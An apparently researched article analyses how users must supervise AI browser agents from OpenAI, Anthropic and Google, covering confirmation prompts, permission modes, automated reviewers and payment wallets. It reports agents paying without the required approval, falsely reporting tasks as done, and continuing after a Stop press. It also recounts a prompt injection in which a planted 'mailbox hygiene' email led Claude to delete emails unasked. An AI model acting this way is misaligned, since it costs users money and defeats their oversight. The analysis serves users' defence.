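Under the app permissions from August, an action can proceed automatically, go to the user for approval, or be refused without the user being asked. If the check on dots sorts actions the same way, the user decides only on those sent for approval. For the rest, the user relies on the check to recognize risk correctly and not to block too much harmless work.

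A separate check that can block the agent's actions could help with failures like the OpenClaw inbox deletion. An instruction in a conversation works only if the model follows it, but a separate check can stop an action even when the model has lost the instruction or treats planted text as a new one. The check still has to interpret the rule. "Ask before contacting clients" clearly covers an email to an existing customer, but it is less clear whether it covers a reply to someone who might become one.

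Users also need foresight to write rules, because a rule has to cover orders that don't exist yet, whereas a confirmation prompt concerns a particular order with a price and a recipient. Most people will probably discover some of the rules they need only after the dot has done something they dislike, although the title of Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* presents rule-writing as preparation to finish before the dot starts.

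ChatGPT's automations similarly rely on instructions given in advance. Since 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, a change in some connected apps can start an automation without a new request. The user describes what ChatGPT should watch for and what it should do, such as preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. An error in that description can repeat every time the event occurs.

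### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 to let agents pay without seeing the user's card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) names Visa, Mastercard and American Express as partners. The wallet is initially available through dots to Pro subscribers in the US. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the purchase for the technology site The Next Web. With the running shoes from earlier as the example, it would go as follows:

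1. The user adds an eligible card to the wallet. This happens only once.
2. The dot finds the shoes and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.
5. The payment network issues a token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
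6. The wallet pays with the token, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card details.
7. The shop delivers the shoes and handles any return.

In the egg purchase, Operator was supposed to ask before paying but didn't. With the wallet, the order of steps four and five guards against this. The network issues the token only after the user approves, so a dot that doesn't ask has no token to pay with. In the earlier model, this should bring *c*, the share of harmful errors that the user gets to see before they take effect, close to 100% for wallet payments.

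The wallet's protection applies only to payments made through it. If the agent is signed in to a grocery site with a saved card, it may be able to buy without a wallet token, leaving the ordinary confirmation prompt as the safeguard. Users who want the stronger protection would have to remove saved cards from the shops their agents can reach.

The security check does less to raise *d*, the share of those errors that the user notices. A fingerprint shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the order. People use the same gesture to unlock their phones many times a day. The review screen helps if it shows the shoe size, and the total would reveal an unexpected second pair. But if the dot has recorded size 42 as the user's choice, the user still has to remember asking for 43 to notice the error.

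Afterwards, the user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. The record of approval could help show that a charge went beyond what the user allowed. It could also make it harder to argue that an order was a mistake when the user approved exactly that order.

The user should also check that an approved purchase went through. Constantin reports that OpenAI warned that fraud systems can flag legitimate agent purchases as suspicious and decline or cancel them, and some businesses block agents. Someone who approved a birthday present and heard nothing more might not discover the cancellation until the present failed to arrive.

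### Approving purchases in advance

OpenAI doesn't intend to keep requiring approval for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters." OpenAI suggests spending limits, purchase categories and time periods as parameters. Users would approve the purchases beforehand, with additional safeguards that build on the current biometric checks and records.

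The user's fingerprint would then authorize a rule instead of an individual order. For example, a user might allow the dot to spend up to $150 on sports equipment in December. This rule restricts how much money a mistake can cost, but it doesn't detect mistakes. The dot could stay within all three limits and still buy shoes in the wrong size, shoes from an unreliable shop, or a tennis racket because of a planted instruction.

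How much they restrict it depends on the kind of limit. If a user allows up to *L* dollars for each purchase and the dot makes *n* purchases, the most the user can lose is

*n* × *L*.

With a limit of $50 per purchase, ten wrong orders could cost $500. A total budget of $150 would cap the loss at $150. "Spending limits" could refer to either, and a user who sets a per-purchase limit thinking it is a total budget could face a much larger bill than expected.

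With delegation, users would also get their first chance to notice a mistake on the receipt instead of the review screen. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for coffee filters or printer paper, which the user knows and can easily return. It makes less sense for flights, which can be costly to cancel.

### The duties since ChatGPT agent

The user's duty to watch changes the most, since OpenAI describes no equivalent of watch mode for the cloud browser. Dots have an Activity View where users can follow and redirect the work if they choose.

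OpenAI has kept some of its earlier advice and still tells users of the cloud browser to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. On the same page, it invites them to close the computer, so in practice they can fulfill this duty in time only if they happen to be watching.

| Duty | ChatGPT agent, 2025 to mid-2026 | Cloud browser, dots and Wallet, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
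| Watching | Enforced during sensitive browser work and advised elsewhere | Optional |
| Confirmation prompt | Before actions with real-world consequences | Before consequential actions, with a biometric check for Wallet purchases |
| Takeover | For sign-ins and when the agent needed help | When the cloud browser is stuck; a secure form handles supported sign-ins |
| Setting rules | Mostly choosing which apps and accounts to connect | Website access, app permissions and Custom Rules |
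| Checking the result | After a requested task | After requested tasks and work the dot began itself |

The cloud browser still uses confirmation and takeover, although takeover matters less now that the secure form covers supported sign-ins. OpenAI is now less specific about what the agent will refuse. It said ChatGPT agent should decline bank transfers, but on the cloud browser's help page it says only that ChatGPT may restrict an action. Users may therefore discover at the final step that they have to finish the task themselves.

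Writing rules has become a much larger job for the user. OpenAI's earlier advice to connect only the apps a task needed suited an agent that worked on one task at a time. A dot works across many tasks, so the user has to set permissions broad enough for it to be useful but narrow enough to protect the accounts it can reach.

Users also have to maintain these rules. A user might choose *Always allow* for a calendar while planning a wedding and forget about it afterward. The permission remains unless the user changes it, and because it is meant to prevent prompts, a later prompt is unlikely to remind them. OpenAI notes that changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the account. To end the access, the user has to disconnect the app and may also need to unlink the account with the app's provider.

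The dot's conversation was hard to review, at least in its first release. Voorhees found that each user could have only one dot, that its conversation quickly became long, and that ChatGPT's search did not cover it. The app listed recent activity, but finding out why an appointment had moved two months earlier could take a lot of scrolling.

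## Anthropic's computer use and Claude in Chrome: the user chooses how often to be asked

Anthropic released computer use as a beta for developers in October 2024, three months before Operator. Developers had to supply the computer, the software that performed each click, and the user interface. Anthropic has since built its own agent products, including Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, and Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across files, apps and websites. In both, the user chooses how often Claude must ask before acting. By November 2026, Anthropic was making a mode in which Claude seldom asks the default on most plans.

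### Confirmation prompts left to developers

Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for the 2024 release, lists four precautions. Three limit what Claude can reach: running it in a virtual machine with few privileges, withholding sensitive data such as account logins, and allowing only a short list of websites. The fourth is to ask a human to confirm decisions with real-world consequences and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies, making a financial transaction or agreeing to terms of service.

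The developer had to build that confirmation prompt, because Claude only requested actions and the developer's program carried them out. Anthropic also told developers to inform users of the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use.

Which actions users were asked to approve therefore depended on how each developer interpreted the advice. One developer might follow Anthropic's suggestion literally and have the agent ask before every cookie banner, while another might have it ask only before payments.

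In 2026 Anthropic still gives developers the same advice about human confirmation. The late October version of its computer-use guide includes a simplified sample loop that runs up to ten rounds of actions and has no confirmation step, so a developer who starts from it has to add one.

### The pilot of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude in Chrome, a browser agent then also known as Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes two controls. Users could grant or revoke access to individual websites, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" removed many of these questions but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites.

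The company cited its test results as the reason for a small initial release. Across 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email, asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new mitigations stopped that attack.

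Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so the 11.2% doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded if a user had been answering confirmation prompts. Some attacks would have been hard to spot even for someone watching closely. Anthropic tested a separate set that included form fields invisible to humans and instructions in web addresses and tab titles. The mitigations cut the success rate on that set from 35.7% to zero.

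Willison called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen but still expected it to fail. He did not think it reasonable to expect users "to make good decisions about the security risks" of such agents. For example, a user might give an agent permission for all of Gmail because they trust the site, even though their inbox contains messages from strangers.

### The current attack figures

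Anthropic has since retired the pilot's test because its newer models no longer fail it. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's announcement of 26 August 2026, reports that no attack in that test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards.

Anthropic now uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and 3.8% against Opus 5, again without extra safeguards. Anthropic then added *probes*, which scan web content for planted instructions before Claude acts on it, and a classifier, which checks each action before it runs. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated as low severity.

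The 21 November 2026 version of Anthropic's safety page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives another figure, under 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8. That figure comes from an internal test of known effective techniques, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

These are large improvements on the pilot, but the 0% and 0.3% results depend on the classifier, which does not run in every permission mode.

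### From "Ask before acting" to Manual

In November 2025, users could approve each action, approve a whole website, or let Claude act without asking, according to Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*. Anthropic added plan approval, called "Follow a plan," on 24 November (*Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, 2025).

By March 2026, plan approval had become the main feature of a mode called "Ask before acting." Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* describes how Claude proposed a plan and, once the user accepted it, worked without further questions except before certain high-risk actions or when it encountered something outside the plan. Flowhat's April 2026 blog post, *What is Claude for Chrome and how it differs from Claude Desktop*, lists this mode alongside the riskier "Act without asking."

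Anthropic had renamed both modes and added a third by 2 August 2026, the date of one version of its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. "Ask before acting" became "Manually approve" (Manual), and "Act without asking" became "Skip all approvals" (Skip). The new mode, "Automatically approve" (Auto), sits between them.

In that version, Manual still meant accepting a plan. On 12 August, Anthropic began turning the extension's side panel into a Cowork session, as it announced in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. According to the 30 August version of the permissions guide, only the older "classic" panel still has plan approval. In the new panel, Claude may ask a question or two about the task, then starts work and asks for approval for each action.

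The same label covers two different duties. A user who reviews a plan answers once, at the start, while a user who approves each action sees what Claude actually proposes to do at every step but has to answer many more requests. Each request in the new panel also includes an "Allow all for this website" option. Choosing it largely restores the site permissions of the pilot, although Claude still asks before sensitive actions.

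### What Auto decides

The November 2026 permissions guide from Anthropic describes the three modes as follows.

| Mode | When Claude asks the user | What the automated reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before each action, or once for a plan in the classic panel, with further questions before sensitive actions | Leaves approval to the user |
| Auto | When it can't find a safer route after a block, and before actions that need permission in every mode | Allows actions it judges safe and blocks the rest |
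| Skip | Only before actions that need permission in every mode | Does not run |

In Auto, the classifier compares an action, such as opening a new website or entering text, with what the user originally asked for. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic doesn't specify in the guide how many blocks this takes in the browser, but in Claude Code, its programming agent, it takes three in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

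Comparing actions with the request should work well against planted instructions, since an attacker usually wants something the user never mentioned. It is less suited to catching ordinary mistakes. If a user asks Claude to send a quote to Anna and the address book has two Annas, an email to the wrong one matches the request closely enough that the classifier could easily let it through. In Manual, the user could at least see the recipient first. Anthropic's browser figures measure attacks and don't cover mistakes like this one.

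Defaults vary by product and plan. The Chrome side panel starts in Auto, unless the user still has the classic panel, for which Anthropic's guide gives no default. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A month later, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* described that rollout as still under way and listed Manual as the default on Enterprise plans, except in the new Chrome panel. For the interface that merges chat and Cowork, the guide mentions only Auto and Manual.

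The Chrome panel saves the user's last choice. This helps someone who prefers Manual, but a user who picks Skip for one harmless job will also start the next session in Skip, perhaps on a different site and with a more sensitive task.

### Actions that still need approval

As of November 2026, four kinds of action require the user's permission in all three modes: changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information into a website, and permanently deleting emails, files or messages. Anthropic has tightened some permission rules and relaxed others since the pilot.

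| Action | Pilot, August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a financial site | Blocked | Claude asks first |
| Sharing or entering personal data | Claude asks first | Claude asks first if the data may be sensitive |
| Making a purchase | Claude asks first | Prohibited in the permissions guide |
| Permanently deleting emails or files | Not among the published examples | Claude asks first |
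| Publishing or sending a message | Claude asks first | In Auto, normally left to the automated reviewer |

Anthropic still blocked financial sites in November 2025. A year later, Claude could open them with the user's permission, but the safety page still strongly advised against using it to manage financial accounts or investments. A user who grants permission without having read that page can now let Claude open sites that the pilot blocked.

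Anthropic also loosened its rule on permanent deletion, which the 30 August version of the permissions guide prohibited but which was allowed with explicit permission by 12 November. This makes Claude more useful for clearing out an inbox, but the user's answer may now be the last safeguard against an attack like the "mailbox hygiene" email.

Messages went to the automated reviewer instead. Anthropic's August announcement of the new panel lists submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file among the actions the reviewer checks in Auto. Downloads may still prompt the user too, because the safety page includes them among the actions Claude confirms.

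Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about purchases. According to the permissions guide, Claude may not make them in any mode. According to the 12 August announcement, Claude asks before making one, and on the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, purchases "wait for you." A user who asks for running shoes can't tell from these documents whether Claude will ask for approval at checkout or refuse. The guide is the most detailed of the three, so it's safer to assume that users will have to complete purchases themselves.

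Anthropic also doesn't explain how Claude's remaining questions work in Skip, where nothing checks its actions automatically. If the model itself has to generate them, a planted instruction that takes control of the model might suppress them too. "Completing instructions from emails or web content" is on the list of prohibited actions, but a successful prompt injection makes the model do this despite the prohibition.

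### Permissions for connected apps

Cowork uses connectors in preference to a browser. Connectors link Claude directly to services such as Gmail or Slack, and each contains tools, for example one for searching email and another for sending it. Users can set a permission for each tool, but how that permission works depends on the mode.

A tool set to "Needs approval" prompts the user in Manual mode. In Auto, it runs without a prompt unless the automated reviewer flags the action, so the user no longer gives the approval. In Skip, it always runs without a prompt.

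In Auto, tools set to "Always allow" bypass the automated reviewer as well as the user, unless the connector marks them as destructive. Someone who chose "Always allow" to avoid prompts in Manual may not realize that, after switching to Auto, those tools get less checking than tools whose settings they never changed.

Users who want to approve every email before it goes out can set the sending tool to "Always ask," an option Anthropic was still rolling out in November 2026. Claude should then ask in every mode, including Skip. The user's answer replaces the automated check, so if they approve an email without reading it, nothing else reviews it. The setting covers only that one tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

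### Scheduled tasks

Claude in Chrome has offered scheduled tasks since November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork added them in February 2026, and from July they could run in the cloud with the user's devices switched off.

The user sets a recurring task's instructions, timing and approval mode in advance (Anthropic, *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, late November version). If the task needs a tool set to "Always ask", it may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. A waiting task is easy to notice, but an incomplete result may not be. For example, a Monday summary of customer complaints could look normal even though Claude never searched the support inbox. Users can avoid this by setting the task to Manual and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks, but that one answer authorizes every later run.

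Anthropic acknowledges the problem of absent users more directly for scheduled tasks than elsewhere. The late October 2026 version of its *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that users can't monitor these tasks in real time. It therefore tells them to begin with low-risk work such as summaries, and not to schedule tasks that access sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo. It also tells them to check the output after every run and pause tasks they no longer need.

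This advice suits the product because people can follow all of it before or after the run. The advice's main weakness is that checking an unremarkable report every morning soon becomes tedious, and the run that goes wrong may look like the others.

### Computer use on the desktop

In March 2026, Anthropic added computer use to its desktop app, first as a research preview. Claude uses it to click and type in the user's own applications when neither a connector nor a browser can do the task, for example when operating a specialized program at work.

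The main control is permission for each app. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (version of 9 November 2026), Claude asks before using an app for the first time. Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users can block others. Anthropic's systems also scan for signs of prompt injection. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but cautions that Claude may occasionally do them anyway.

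Permission for an app is broad. A user who gives Claude access to an email program to find an attachment has also given it access to a program that can send mail. Claude's actions in a permitted app can also have effects outside it. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link can open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't prevent the page from opening.

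Anthropic tells users to be especially careful because computer use has no sandbox to separate Claude from the rest of the machine. It asks them to monitor Claude's work, particularly at first. The product makes monitoring harder because, on recent Macs, Claude works in background windows by default so that the user can do something else, and it continues if they step away. Users who want to supervise can switch to "Full control," in which Claude takes over the screen, but then they can't use the computer for anything else.

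### What the safety page asks of users

In the November 2026 version of the Claude in Chrome safety page, Anthropic asks users to:

- start with trusted sites, and avoid unfamiliar ones or those with content from unknown sources;
- use a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking or healthcare;
- keep confidential information out of view, because Claude takes screenshots;
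- begin with simple tasks and write specific requests;
- review Claude's proposed actions before approving them, especially on new websites;
- stop the task immediately if Claude changes the subject, opens unexpected sites or requests sensitive information, and report the problem;
- avoid financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, and sites that contain other people's personal information.

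Users can do most of this before the task begins, so it is compatible with Auto. The request to review proposed actions is less compatible because Auto rarely proposes any.

The duty to stop suspicious behavior is the hardest to reconcile with the default because, as with OpenAI's cloud browser, someone has to be watching. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, users can turn on notifications that tell them when Claude needs permission or has finished, so they can "focus on other work". An attack that gets past the classifier might not trigger either notification. The user might return to a completed task and never learn that Claude had also visited another site.

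In its Cowork safety guide, Anthropic tells users to match supervision to the stakes by switching to Manual when a task involves sensitive accounts, a new site or tool, or mistakes that would be hard to undo. This is sensible, but users have to judge the danger before starting, and a task that seems routine, such as sorting email, can be dangerous if a message contains planted instructions.

Switching to Manual also isn't safer for everyone. Suppose the automated reviewer stops a share *a* of harmful actions, and a user who is watching catches a share *w* of the rest in time. Auto then prevents

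*a* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

of the harm. In Manual, if the user approves each action separately, the protection is roughly *d*, the share of harmful actions that the user notices when asked. If the reviewer stops 80% and the user has left the room, Auto prevents 80% of the harm. A user in Manual who notices half of the harmful actions prevents only 50%, while one who notices 95% does better than Auto. For its coding agent, Anthropic found that the reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did, but it has published no such comparison for everyday browser tasks, where a harmful action may be an email to the wrong Anna.

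The last item on the list conflicts with the product's purpose more than with its default mode. Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards, older business systems and vendor portals that have no connector, which Claude reaches through the user's existing sign-ins. Many of these are work accounts with sensitive company data. Ordinary inboxes and calendars also contain other people's personal information, yet Anthropic gave managing calendars and drafting email replies as early uses. Users who follow the advice strictly would have to give up much of what Anthropic advertises. Under the same safety page, users who don't follow it remain responsible for whatever Claude does in those accounts.

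## Google's Gemini Agent and Chrome auto browse: approve the plan, then answer notifications

Google's August 2026 help page for auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser, describes the same routine for every user. The user approves a plan, the agent starts work, and a notification appears when the agent needs the user. Auto browse has no equivalent of Anthropic's permission modes. Users can turn it off, but Google describes no setting for how often it asks for them.

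Google announced its first browser agent, a research prototype called Project Mariner, in December 2024. Mariner was a Chrome extension that could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked the user for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. The user couldn't use the browser while Mariner worked, so watching was hard to avoid. In 2025 Google moved Mariner to cloud computers, where it could run several tasks at once, and then brought the work into the Gemini app and Chrome.

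### Reviewing the plan

Auto browse reached paying subscribers in the US in January 2026. The user typed a request into Chrome's side panel, and the agent replied "Task started" and opened a new tab, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*. Google's April 2026 instructions also include no step between the user submitting the request and the agent working on it.

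By July, Google had added plan approval. The user now reads the plan, checks that the agent has correctly understood the request, the open page and any personal information, and clicks "Start Task." Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* reports that Gemini on the phone also shows the user its plan to check before the task begins.

In April, Google warned that auto browse could share information from the chat with websites. In July, it added that the agent could also draw on the user's preferences, previously shared details and connected apps, and might pass personal information to the sites it chose. Users can therefore use the plan review to correct the details the agent has about them. For example, if Gemini has taken a shoe size of 42 from an old order, it is easiest to change it to 43 at this stage.

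Users who approve the plan also agree in advance to share some of their details with sites. Google notes that Gemini chooses the sites, so a user who approves "compare prices at several shops" may not know which shops will receive their details.

### What comes back to the user

After that, the user can visit other sites while auto browse works in its own tab. The side panel shows each step. When the agent needs something from the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser with a button that leads to the task. A user who has switched to another program could easily miss it, though this usually only delays the task.

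In the August version of the help page, Google divides the steps that need a person into three groups.

| What the user does | Google's examples |
|---|---|
| Takes over and completes the step | Finalizing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
| Reviews and confirms the step | Starting a task, sending a communication, modifying the user's data, submitting a web form, scheduling an event, opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data |
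| Gives permission | Letting the agent sign in with a saved password |

The steps in the first row all commit the user to something, and signing up for a paid subscription can involve all three. Google says only that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over and "aims to ask" for confirmation, so it doesn't guarantee that Gemini will ask at every step listed.

Users must click the final buy button themselves, according to both the January reporting and the August help page. If they ask the agent to publish something, they should expect to be consulted, but it is unclear whether they or the agent will make the final click. In January, 9to5Google reported that users had to press the button themselves when posting to social media. Google's launch post, *The new era of browsing*, said auto browse would either ask for confirmation or have the user complete tasks such as purchases and posts. The August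 help page doesn't mention social media, and it lists "sending communications" among the steps the user only confirms.

### Saved passwords

Auto browse can sign in to websites through Google Password Manager, Chrome's built-in password store. The user has to allow this the first time. The password manager then fills in the login without exposing the password to Gemini, a protection similar to that of OpenAI's secure form.

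A user's permission for Gemini to sign in to a site can outlast the task it was given for. Chrome keeps a list of sites labeled "Gemini can sign in for you," and the agent can sign in to them automatically until the user deletes them. A person who allowed this in March to download one phone bill may have forgotten it by autumn, when the agent signs in to the same account to look into a cheaper contract. Because signing in no longer interrupts the task, the user loses that chance to see what the agent is doing.

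### Google's list of possible failures

Google's help page is unusually direct about how the agent can go wrong, and has named the same five kinds of mistake since at least April 2026. The second and third columns below are inferences about what each mistake would mean for a user who has gone to do something else.

| Possible mistake | What the absent user learns | Where the mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
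| Following instructions incorrectly or clicking the wrong link or button | Nothing, unless it leads to a step that needs the user | On the task tab, as it happens |
| Completing a purchase without permission | Nothing | On the receipt or card statement |
| Putting the wrong quantity in the cart, or forgetting an item | An ordinary request to take over at checkout | In the basket |
| Reporting a task as done when it isn't, or when the agent could have done more | That the task is finished | On the website, if the user checks |
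| Asking the user to take over when the agent can normally do the step | A request to take over | On the task tab |

The second mistake is the most serious for a user waiting for a notification, because the agent skips the step that should have brought them back. Google reserves payment for the user, but the agent still has to recognize the payment step and stop. If it doesn't, and the shop has the user's card on file, the order can go through, much as in Operator's egg purchase.

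A user who gets no notification therefore can't tell whether the agent is still comparing prices or has already placed the order. In the earlier model, where *c* is the share of harmful errors the agent asks about, a user who only answers notifications can prevent at most *c* of the harm, however carefully they read each one. Google's help page doesn't give a figure for *c* or the frequency of the five mistakes.

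Good performance can make this worse. If the agent correctly stops at checkout in 98 of 100 orders, then after a few dozen orders the user has good reason to expect a notification and little reason to watch the tab. The user would probably not notice the two purchases the agent makes without asking until the charge appeared.

A false report of success is harder to spot because it gives the user a reason to stop paying attention. Google's suggested uses at launch included renewing licences. If the agent reports a renewal as complete but has missed the last page of the form, the user may find out only when the licence expires.

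The unnecessary takeover seems to do less immediate harm. It wastes a minute but brings the user to the page, where they might notice another error. Like the false alarms from Operator's monitor, though, it may teach people to click through notifications without reading them, even when one is about a payment.

### Monitoring in a background tab

Google tells users to guard against these mistakes by watching Gemini work. It calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says its safeguards aren't meant to replace user monitoring. It also holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

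This is hard to reconcile with a product that works in a background tab and can run several tasks at once. In August 2026, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could request up to 200 tasks a day. If each task took three minutes, watching them all one after another would take ten hours. Watching the 20 a day allowed on the cheaper Pro plan would take one hour, which is more plausible.

Google asks users to pay extra attention during important tasks, on sites with financial, legal or medical information, whenever a mistake could matter, and in chats that also use connected apps. A user could reasonably watch those and let the agent search for hotels alone. For tasks the user didn't watch, Chrome marks the sites Gemini visited with an icon in the browsing history. This helps the user spot a wrong or unfamiliar site afterwards, but the history doesn't show what the agent typed there.

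### Gemini Agent and the 7 a.m. inbox

Gemini Agent worked from the Gemini app rather than Chrome, and used a remote browser as well as services such as Gmail and Calendar. According to the May 2026 version of Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, it was an experimental feature for Ultra subscribers in the US.

It too began with a plan, which the user could change by typing a correction. The user then confirmed or declined each task, or chose "Confirm all." That button is convenient when every task is harmless, but it also lets someone approve an email to a client in the same click as seven routine searches.

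Gemini Agent asked the user for confirmation before making a purchase, whereas auto browse has the user finalize the purchase. Gemini Agent also asked the user to take control of the remote browser to enter passwords and payment details.

Google's help page described tasks done "with your supervision" and called active supervision the most important protection, but it also explained how to set up recurring tasks. Google warned that users might be unable to stop an unintended action if a recurring task ran while they were offline, and told them not to schedule anything important or sensitive. Some browser tasks might still wait for confirmation.

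One of Google's examples shows how hard that advice is to apply. Every morning at 7, the agent reads the user's unread email, summarizes it, creates follow-up tasks and archives whatever is unimportant. The task looks safe to schedule because archiving is easy to reverse, but if the agent misjudges an email from the tax office, it may both archive it and leave it out of the summary. The user would then have to search the archive to notice, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary. Google listed changes to the user's data among the actions that normally need confirmation, but it didn't explain whether the agent would ask before archiving each morning.

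Another example is safer because the user asks to make the final decision. The user has the agent fill in a coffee order for the nearest drive-through "so all I need to do is confirm." Anyone can add an instruction like this to give the agent a definite place to stop, but it only works if the agent follows it.

### Auto browse at work

Google also offers auto browse to organizations. The June 2026 version of its *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*, an introduction for business users, suggests using auto browse to book flights and a hotel for a conference, or to save travel receipts from email as PDFs in a particular Google Drive folder.

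Chrome's enterprise policies let administrators turn off Gemini in Chrome and block websites in the browsers they manage. A block should restrict both the agent and the employee, since auto browse works in the employee's own browser. Blocking a travel site to stop the agent from booking there would therefore also stop employees from using it. If the site stays open, the administrator relies on the employee to check the dates and finalize the payment.

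Google has made some of its agent features unavailable to work accounts. Gemini Agent required a personal account in May, and the payment, texting and email features that Google added in November also require one.

### Spark: a stop button that may not stop the task

Google introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background around the clock, on 19 May 2026. At the launch, GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail* reported that Google said Spark would never take high-stakes actions, such as spending money or sending email, without checking first. The August version of Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says less firmly that Gemini "is designed to ask" before such actions, and it repeats Google's warning that the safeguards can't rule out every risk.

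Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) reported that, from late July, Spark could use auto browse in the user's own Chrome and, with permission, use saved logins. The user approves the connection once per device and then confirms every task that involves browsing.

When auto browse runs on its own, the user can stop it by clicking "Stop" or closing the task tab. When Spark has started the browsing, the "Stop" button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing in that browser. Gemini then tries to continue the task, possibly in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task itself, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's text box.

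Someone who sees the agent typing their address into a suspicious site will probably press the nearest stop button and assume the danger has passed, but the agent could then return to the site from the cloud. Shutting the laptop may not stop it either, because Spark can switch to the remote browser when the device becomes unavailable. The remote browser stops when a site asks for a sign-in, which limits what the agent can reach there unless a session from an earlier task is still open.

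Spark can also run up to 15 tasks at once, and Google tells users to check them regularly for requests. Each task has a work panel that shows the completed, current and planned steps and the files Gemini has read or changed. In July, Google added more detail to the notifications that ask for input (*What's new for Gemini Spark*, 2026). That should help users decide which waiting task to open first, but it doesn't help with tasks that haven't requested input.

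### Tasks on Gemini 4

Google renamed Spark "Tasks" in October 2026 (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). The same month, it brought Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, to paying users of the Gemini app. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was free in six countries. The free version runs on another new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Auto browse is spreading more slowly. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google was extending it to AI Plus subscribers in the US and India.

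The November update lets Gemini complete purchases for US users instead of leaving the final step to them, according to Google's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The user names an item and a maximum price. When Gemini finds the item within budget, it prepares the order and sends an itemized summary. The user approves with one tap and a check on their device, and Gemini pays through Google Pay with a single-use virtual card.

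Tying payment to the user's approval should make it much harder for the agent to buy without asking, as with ChatGPT Wallet, which launched four days earlier. But the user now approves a summary, whereas auto browse took them to the shop's own checkout. If the summary gives only the brand and price, they could miss a wrong shoe size.

The timing of the approval request may also make it harder to read carefully. Gemini can watch for a price drop or a restock, so the request may arrive weeks after the user set the task, when they no longer remember which model they wanted. They may also feel pressed to approve before the item sells out. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes the price limit as a hard spending cap, but this only keeps users from overpaying.

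Rijo reports that Google acknowledges Gemini still makes mistakes and still sometimes hands the final click back to the user. People used to approving purchases with one tap may therefore believe they have bought something that is still in their basket.

Users can now also start tasks by text message or by forwarding an email. Google promises in the release notes that when users work by text message, Gemini "always pauses" for a tap before major actions such as sending or booking. A forwarded email may contain text written by strangers, which becomes part of the user's request. Gemini replies only to the user, with a link to review and confirm the results, so someone who plants instructions in the email at least can't use that reply to reach anyone else.

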